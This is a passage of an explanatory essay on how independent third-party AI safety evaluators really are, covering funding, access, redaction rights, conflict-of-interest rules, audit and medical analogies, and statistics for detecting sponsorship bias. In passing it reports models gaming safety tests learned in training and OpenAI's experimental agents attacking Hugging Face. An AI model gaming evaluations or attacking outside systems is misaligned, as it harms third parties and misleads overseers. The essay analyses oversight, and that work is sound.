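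An evaluator with no personal or financial ties to OpenAI would have had the same worry, because it would also have needed OpenAI's permission to investigate the next incident.

### The case for public agencies

A public agency with legal powers wouldn't need that permission, which is the main reason to give governments more of the work. Some former officials have raised the problem. Conrad Stosz, the former head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, objected in September to companies choosing their own auditors. He now heads governance at Transluce, which OpenAI chose as one of its assessors two months after he objected. Rumman Chowdhury, who was the US science envoy for AI under President Biden, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

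The companies' bargaining power also affects how thoroughly evaluators can test a model. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release, although the forum's standard says that independent evaluations often need at least 20. SecureBio cut back its plans and then got only four. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, says outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo therefore wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

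Government evaluators would still have some of METR's problems. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with AI companies during their careers. An agency would have to recruit from the same small field and would usually pay less. Politicians could also put pressure on it, and President Trump has praised the companies' "self-policing".

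One compromise is for governments to license private evaluators. The nonprofit Fathom has promoted this idea, and the FRONTIER Act would adopt it nationally. In September, Governor Newsom signed two California bills, one creating a framework for such organisations and the other a register of AI auditors. Anthropic had supported both since August. OpenAI formally endorsed them on the day Newsom signed them, too late for its support to have had much effect on whether they passed.

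Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, says government oversight is necessary because evaluators that rely on AI companies for income may end up "rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their customers. Licensing would let the government remove an evaluator that did this. But if companies could choose among licensed evaluators and pay them directly, they would have a reason to pick the most lenient, and officials would have to check the evaluators' work often enough to catch lax evaluations.

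## How to assess the independence of safety research

METR's critics and defenders mostly agree on the facts about its donors, friendships and free computing, but disagree about which of those facts matter. The argument would be easier to settle if people checked the same things for every evaluator and said beforehand what would count as a problem.

### Findings, organisations and fields

A finding is independent if people can check it without trusting anyone who has a stake in it. When a company reports that its open-weight model refuses to help with weapons, anyone can download the model and test the claim. METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is close to the opposite extreme, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).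 METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In a post printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the missing details would have helped other developers go faster.

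He may be right about the danger, but readers must then rely almost entirely on METR's word. Who produced a finding matters more when the finding is harder to check.

An organisation is independent if it could publish something damaging about a company and still have its money, staff and access a year later. Independence doesn't guarantee good work, because some difficulties affect even evaluators with no ties to anybody. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, warns that the science of loss-of-control risk is too immature for much real auditing. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that companies seldom make claims precise enough for anyone to verify, and that a model's good score on a safety test may only mean that it learned to game the test during training.

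A field is independent if somebody in it would notice when most of its organisations made the same mistake. One thing that can be measured is how concentrated its funding is. If *s* is each funder's share of the money, then

effective number of funders = 1 / (sum of all the *s*²).

A field that gets 70 per cent of its money from one funder and 10 per cent from each of three others has an effective number of funders of 1 / 0.52, or about 1.9, so it is roughly as concentrated as a field with two equal funders. The same calculation works for access. Only a handful of companies can let anyone see an unreleased frontier model, however many donors AI safety attracts.

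An organisation with an obvious stake in the results can still publish a believable finding, as OpenAI did when it admitted that its o3 model often gave false answers about people. And a field full of honest organisations can still neglect a problem such as chatbot addiction.

### Eight things to check

| Dimension | What to measure | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Direct funding | Share of income from the company or its rivals, including free use of models; whether payment depends on the result | Evaluators' own statements; US charities' tax returns, which usually omit donors' names |
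| Indirect funding and equity | Company shares that staff, their families and donors own; income at risk if the shares fell by half | Some foundations' holdings; little about individuals |
| Control of access | Systems, data, interviews and days requested, against those granted | Usually a summary of the terms |
| Control of publication | Who can approve, redact or delay a report; how much evidence they removed | Often stated in the report; contracts stay private |
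| Choice of questions | What the evaluator proposed to study, against its final assignment | Little, unless the evaluator publishes its proposal |
| Staff movement | Jobs, consulting and job talks with the company or its rivals, before and after | Most career histories; few job talks |
| Personal ties | Partners, relatives, housemates and close friends at the company | Only what people disclose |
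| Power to dismiss the evaluator | Who can end the work, on what grounds and at what notice | Almost nothing |

Two of the best-known evaluators have opposite policies on direct funding from AI companies. METR takes none. Apollo Research generally asks the companies to pay a fair market price for its work, but it refuses other grants or investments from companies it evaluates and takes anyone with a financial interest in a company off that evaluation. Fees are easy to see and measure, but an evaluator has only about half a dozen frontier companies to sell to, so losing one customer could hurt it badly. Donations avoid this problem but make the evaluator dependent on donors, who may own shares in the companies.

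Assessors' access depends on whom they can talk to and how much time they have, as well as on which computer systems and files they can see. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI limits which employees assessors can talk to and, in many cases, gets to approve each member of their teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, as the article discloses. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack received so many files from OpenAI, and had so few days to study them, that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's.

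Readers can easily overlook how the research questions were chosen, because a report doesn't show it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a developer state its safety claims and that evaluators then try to verify or falsify them. That should produce clearer results than a general request to investigate, but it also lets the developer decide much of what gets tested. If the developer makes no claim about users' mental health, for example, evaluators have no such claim to test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that affect people most.

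An evaluator's ties to a company's competitors also matter. An evaluator with a stake in OpenAI has a reason to be hard on Anthropic, and readers might mistake its harshness for independence.

### The evaluators' own rules

Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members have published two sets of rules. Transluce's *Governance* dates the earlier one, a standard and checklist called AEF-1, to December 2025. The later one is an open letter from September 2026, which Geoffrey Hinton and more than 100 others signed after the frontier companies promised to embed evaluators. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions:

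- Frontier companies don't own or govern the evaluator, have no other significant business with it, and never make payment depend on what it finds. The evaluator has full editorial control.
- Each company admits several evaluators with different expertise, and they can say publicly where they disagree.
- Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company can ask only for limited redactions, within a fixed time.
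- The company can't retaliate over unflattering findings, whether by suing or by making the evaluator's funding disappear.
- Evaluators get the access of highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

These conditions are demanding. Accenture fails the first because it has other business with Anthropic, and none of OpenAI's four assessors seems to meet the last. The letter is weaker on staff and donors, because it asks evaluators to disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest but doesn't limit employees' previous jobs or donors' shares. Several signatories run evaluation organisations or work for them, so they were partly writing rules for themselves, although academics such as Arvind Narayanan and Joy Buolamwini also signed.

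AEF-1 has the same weakness. Evaluators must state whether anyone working on an evaluation "simultaneously" works for the company or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman points out that somebody who left the company last month can truthfully answer no. So can somebody who is negotiating a job there. One of his examples is Luke Hewitt, who advised OpenAI on AI persuasion and is listed as a contributor to its safety report on GPT-4o. Hewitt later co-wrote a Transluce study of how chatbots, including GPT-4o, handle mental health. AEF-1 also forbids the company under evaluation to control the evaluator. It doesn't expressly forbid a competitor to do so, but it does require disclosure of a competitor's shares in the evaluator.

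AEF-1 contains a general duty to disclose potential conflicts of interest, and METR did disclose its evaluator's job talks with Anthropic, so Bak-Coleman's view that the standard makes captured evaluations look independent is too harsh. But people in a hurry answer only the questions on a checklist, so those questions should cover the common cases. Adding a question about the previous four years would fix most of this.

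Under METR's conflict-of-interest policy, staff are to write down the full details of any potential conflict among those working on an assessment, and what each person contributed. They then ask whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if METR published all of it.

Asking what a reasonable outsider would think is useful because it covers ties that a form might not list and doesn't require proof that a tie changed the result. One weakness is that METR itself decides what the outsider would think, although people with no friends at METR are best placed to judge that. Another is that the wording refers to staff who work on the assessment, so a donor's Anthropic shares seem to fall outside it. Bak-Coleman applies the question to the whole network of donors and evaluators and reaches a much less reassuring answer.

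METR could test whether disclosing conflicts of interest changes how much readers trust an assessment. It could show the assessment to a few hundred readers, tell half of them about the conflicts, and compare how much each half trusted the conclusions.

### Rules for auditors and medical researchers

Financial auditors face a similar question about their independence, but a regulator decides the answer. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) considers whether a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would doubt that the auditor could be impartial. If so, the company may need a new audit.

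After Enron's collapse, Congress added more specific rules in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. An auditor can't sell most kinds of consulting to a company it audits. The partner in charge must hand over after five years. A committee of independent directors, rather than the managers, hires and pays the auditor. If a member of the audit team becomes the client's chief executive or chief financial officer within a year, the firm can't do the next audit. The accounting profession's own code goes further and requires an auditor who is negotiating a job with a client to leave the audit.

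METR's evaluator would have had to step aside under that code, and Accenture's other business with Anthropic would at least have raised serious questions. Auditors and their close relatives also can't own shares in a client. That rule is harder to apply to AI, because evaluators recruit former AI company employees, who, as Koivula and Tlaie note, often can't sell their shares for some time. These recruits could still evaluate other companies, but they would have a stake in how a competitor fared.

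Even so, companies still pay their own financial auditors, which leaves the main conflict of interest in place. The rules make up for this partly through a public board that inspects auditors' files and can fine them or bar them from the work, but no such board inspects AI evaluators.

Medical journals rely much more on disclosure. The policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors is about a page long, compared with 19 pages for AEF-1, and Bak-Coleman cites it to show how briefly the essentials can be stated. The committee asks authors to disclose their financial ties over the previous three years, while *PNAS*, a general science journal, asks about the previous four. The committee also asks what part the sponsor played in the study, and tells authors to avoid contracts that would let a sponsor block publication. Many AI evaluators have signed contracts that don't meet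 this standard.

Some medical rules require more than disclosure. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology treat a panel member's tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a product that competes with the one under discussion. A member with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations the tie affects. An evaluator could adopt a similar rule by letting a former OpenAI employee explain how OpenAI's systems work while others decide the report's conclusions.

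US law also makes drug and device companies report most payments to doctors, and the government publishes them in a searchable database. Readers can use it to find payments that doctors forgot or chose not to declare. A similar register could be set up for AI safety research. It would cost AI companies very little, since they already know whom they pay.

### Three arrangements compared

| | Company's own safety team | Donor-funded evaluator inside a company | Government institute |
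|---|---|---|---|
| Direct funding | All from the company | None from the company, except free use of models | Taxpayers |
| Indirect funding and equity | Staff usually own shares | Staff may have to own none; donors may own some | Ethics rules can limit staff shares; ministers may want the company's investment |
| Control of access | Managers decide; usually the widest access | The company agrees to it | The company agrees to it, unless a law requires it |
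| Control of publication | The company | The evaluator, subject to redactions | Officials, who may keep results secret |
| Choice of questions | Managers | Evaluator and company negotiate | Ministers and agency heads |
| Staff movement | Frequent, between companies | Frequent, in both directions | Frequent, since the agency needs the same skills |
| Personal ties | Colleagues and friends | Common in a small field | Likely, for the same reason |
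| Power to dismiss | The company can dismiss anyone | The company can end access but not close the evaluator | The government can cut the budget; the company may be able to stop cooperating |

The company's own team looks worst on almost every row, but it does work that nobody else can. NTIA, a telecommunications agency in the US Department of Commerce, concluded that self-assessments are unlikely to be enough and that independence is the basis of auditing in other fields. But it also noted that forcing companies to open internal evaluations to outsiders might make them less rigorous. Engineers who expect a lawyer or a journalist to read every memo will write blander ones. So it makes sense to give internal teams some privacy and rely on someone else for public assurance.

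Giving each column a mark out of eight would be misleading, because strength on one dimension can't make up for weakness on another. Suppose an evaluator has no financial or personal ties, chooses its own questions and sees everything, but the company can veto its reports. It would score seven out of eight, and the public might learn nothing from it. An evaluator with two or three moderate conflicts and a firm right to publish would score lower but be far more useful.

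The right weights also depend on the question. A researcher's friendship with an Anthropic employee matters a good deal when the question is whether Anthropic's managers can be trusted, but hardly at all in an automated test that anyone can rerun. A score would also have to account for missing information, because if an unknown tie counted as no tie, evaluators could raise their score by disclosing less.

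A better use of the table is to find the one row that could undermine a particular finding, then check the evaluator's record on it. METR's position at Anthropic raises the fear that it will defer to the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supports the main conclusion of the company's August report, that the catastrophic risk from models as of mid-July was low. But it contradicts Anthropic on a point with practical consequences, because METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A reader worried about that row would want to know how often METR disagrees, and whether it ever does so on the main conclusion.

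### Testing for bias with statistics

With enough studies, researchers could look for sponsorship bias directly. They would collect studies of the same question, such as whether a model's safeguards resist attack, and remove the names of authors and sponsors. Two people would then separately label each result as favourable to the developer or not, using rules written in advance. The researchers would then compare how often sponsored studies and other studies favoured the developer.

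The number of studies needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 7.84 × (*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)) / (*p* − *q*)².

Here *p* is the share of sponsored studies with favourable results and *q* is the share among the others. The 7.84 comes from the conventional choices of a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference when none exists and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. If 70 per cent of sponsored studies and 50 per cent of others are favourable, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.46 / 0.04, or about 90 studies in each group.

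| Favourable among sponsored studies | Favourable among others | Studies needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 36 |
| 70% | 50% | 90 |
| 64% | 50% | 190 |
| 60% | 50% | 380 |

The gap in the third row is about as large as the funding effect on drug trials in the Cochrane review. AI safety doesn't yet have 190 sponsored studies of one narrow question, so a bias that large could exist without anyone being able to detect it. A comparison with only 20 studies in each group would miss even the 20-point gap about three times out of four, so a finding of "no significant difference" from such a sample is very weak evidence that there is no bias.

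Studies from one organisation also tend to resemble each other, which raises the number needed. If the 90 studies in each group came from nine organisations, ten from each, and results within an organisation had a correlation of 0.2, researchers would need about 250 studies per group.

Comparing sponsored studies with other studies could hide a bias towards the sponsor. Companies may give their best access to evaluators they pay, and better access could turn up more problems, making sponsored studies look harsher than they would have with ordinary access. It would be better to have two teams, one with ties to the developer and one without, test the same models under the same conditions. Suppose both teams reached a favourable result for 48 per cent of models, only the team with ties did for 22 per cent, and only the other team did for 2 per cent. The team with ties would then have favourable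 results for 70 per cent of models and the other team for 50 per cent, and about 45 models would be enough to detect that gap.

"Favourable" is ambiguous in AI safety, because a frightening result may help a company that wants regulation. Researchers should therefore record separately whether a result makes the product look good and whether it supports what the company is asking of lawmakers, since funding might affect only one of these.

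These checks miss unpublished studies. Medical journals have addressed this since 2005 by refusing to publish most trials that weren't publicly registered before they began. A register of AI evaluations would let outsiders count how many started but never produced a report. It could list the evaluator, company, general subject and date without including sensitive details.

### Access against distance

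The evaluators who see most are usually the ones closest to the company, so access can be worth some loss of freedom to publish. To take invented figures, suppose an embedded evaluator finds 80 per cent of a company's serious problems and manages to publish 70 per cent of what it finds, while an outsider finds 30 per cent and publishes everything. The public would learn of 56 per cent of the problems from the embedded evaluator and 30 per cent from the outsider. The embedded evaluator would reveal more than the outsider as long as it published over 37.5 per cent of what it found.

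If the two miss problems independently, using both would bring the total to about 69 per cent. The Forum's letter similarly recommends embedded evaluation as a complement to wider access for independent researchers. But the calculation leaves out the danger that people may take an embedded evaluator's silence as reassurance, which would make the problems it found but couldn't publish worse than if nobody had looked.

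A company can also use access as a reward. Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, according to Reuters. SecureBio is in the lowest, and Anthropic said it would consider giving the group more access and freedom to publish after its current review. It's reasonable for a company to start cautiously with a new partner, but this gives the evaluator a reason to make its first review agreeable.

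SecureBio's rules don't let AI developers redact results to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. Anthropic's right of approval could override those rules, and outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would ever use it that way. Anthropic could remove much of the doubt by publishing the criteria an evaluator must meet to move up a tier and leaving the review's conclusions out of them.

SecureBio checks whether a model has been trained on its test questions. It keeps some questions entirely private and compares the model's scores on those with its scores on the questions SecureBio shares. A model that scores much higher on the shared questions was probably trained on them. Unlike a promise from the company, this check works even if the company is dishonest.

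### Remedies and how they fail

Frontier AI companies prefer to keep outside assessment flexible. Frontier Model Forum (2025), a report from their industry body, recommends it "where appropriate", to build confidence in safety claims and add expertise. Without a law, each company will decide when it is appropriate.

**Pooled industry funds.** Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said of embedded evaluators that "the problem, as always, is money", in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Koivula and Tlaie model their proposed common fund on the German inspection body TÜV. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Because the association was also the insurer, a lenient inspection could cost it money. An AI fund would not have this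 incentive to be strict unless it also paid for accidents.

A voluntary fund can fail if its largest contributors threaten to leave or choose its board. The American board that inspects auditors avoids this by charging public companies a compulsory fee. A fee of 1 per cent on a billion-dollar training run would raise $10 million, which is not far below the contributions METR received in 2024. But even with secure funding, an evaluator can still lose access to a company's models.

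**Assigned evaluators.** If a regulator or a lottery chose the evaluator, companies couldn't shop around for a lenient one. Random assignment was part of the reforms that worked in Gujarat, where auditors were plentiful and the measurements were simple. AI has few qualified evaluators, and random assignment offers little protection if only one is available. METR has struggled to hire enough researchers even with its new donations, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. If no evaluator could work at two companies at once, six frontier companies would need at least six capable teams, and more if the teams rotated.

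**Legal protection for outside testing.** In March 2024, more than 200 researchers asked AI companies for a "safe harbor", a promise not to ban or sue people who test their products in good faith. ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks* reports their complaint that broad rules against misuse discouraged audits. Software companies already have such arrangements and often pay people who report flaws. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) describes a workshop that October where many speakers wanted the same for AI.

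Legal protection for outside researchers is probably the cheapest remedy, and it helps people whom no company would invite in. They don't need a contract, so they have nothing to lose by criticizing a company harshly. But when someone tries to get a bomb recipe out of a model, it is hard to tell whether they are a researcher or a criminal. The protection also covers only products already on sale, so it wouldn't have let anybody discover what OpenAI's experimental agents were doing before they attacked Hugging Face.

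Competition among licensed private evaluators might make the checks cheaper and keep them up to date, but it might also make them easier to pass. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities and could choose the agency that offered the most favorable rating. The agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed.

AI Now Institute and two other advocacy groups have criticised reliance on auditors whom companies hire. In a passage that NTIA quotes, they warned that such arrangements "tend to further empower industry leaders" and overburden small businesses. This reliance is therefore open to both accusations of capture, weak scrutiny of large companies and extra costs for small ones. A government could reduce the danger by choosing each company's regulator, but then the regulators would no longer compete for customers. Alternatively,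 companies could choose their regulators and the government could punish regulators whose clients have serious accidents, but in a catastrophe that punishment would come too late.

### When the government is the evaluator

Public money frees an evaluator from relying on companies but makes it depend on politicians. This can affect nonprofits too. METR has a contract to help the European AI Office assess loss-of-control risks, which METR describes as a small part of its income, and Britain's AI Security Institute is among its supporters. Support of that size is not a reason for concern, but it would be if METR ever had to judge how well either body was doing its job.

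Government institutes can be captured in the ways that Stigler's successors described for banks and airlines. They hire from the same small field as METR and get most of their information about unreleased models from the developers. Unless a law gives them a right of access, they also have to keep the developers willing to cooperate, as METR does.

Ministers can have their own reasons to please a company. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day it announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore uses of AI in public services. Nothing suggests that Anthropic asked for the change, and the government may simply have wanted the institute to concentrate on weapons and crime. But the government was able to narrow what the institute would study, and no embedded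 evaluator's contract could have prevented that.

Political pressure can also work against a company. A government that is fighting a developer over military use of its models might welcome an evaluation that makes the models look dangerous, and that evaluation could be unfair even if it were independent of the industry.

The eight dimensions also apply to government institutes. Outsiders can ask whether an institute has a multi-year budget, whether a minister can dismiss its head for an unwelcome report, whether it must publish its results, and how soon its staff can join a company they have tested. The European AI Office has held a workshop on what independence to require of outside evaluators, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results. The same requirements could apply to government evaluators.

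Several governments could also test the same model separately and publish their results. British, American and European officials answer to different politicians and want different things from AI companies. If one government's institute softened its verdict to please a minister or a developer, another might contradict it. This check would be weaker if the institutes all relied on the same companies for access, or agreed on their conclusions before publishing.
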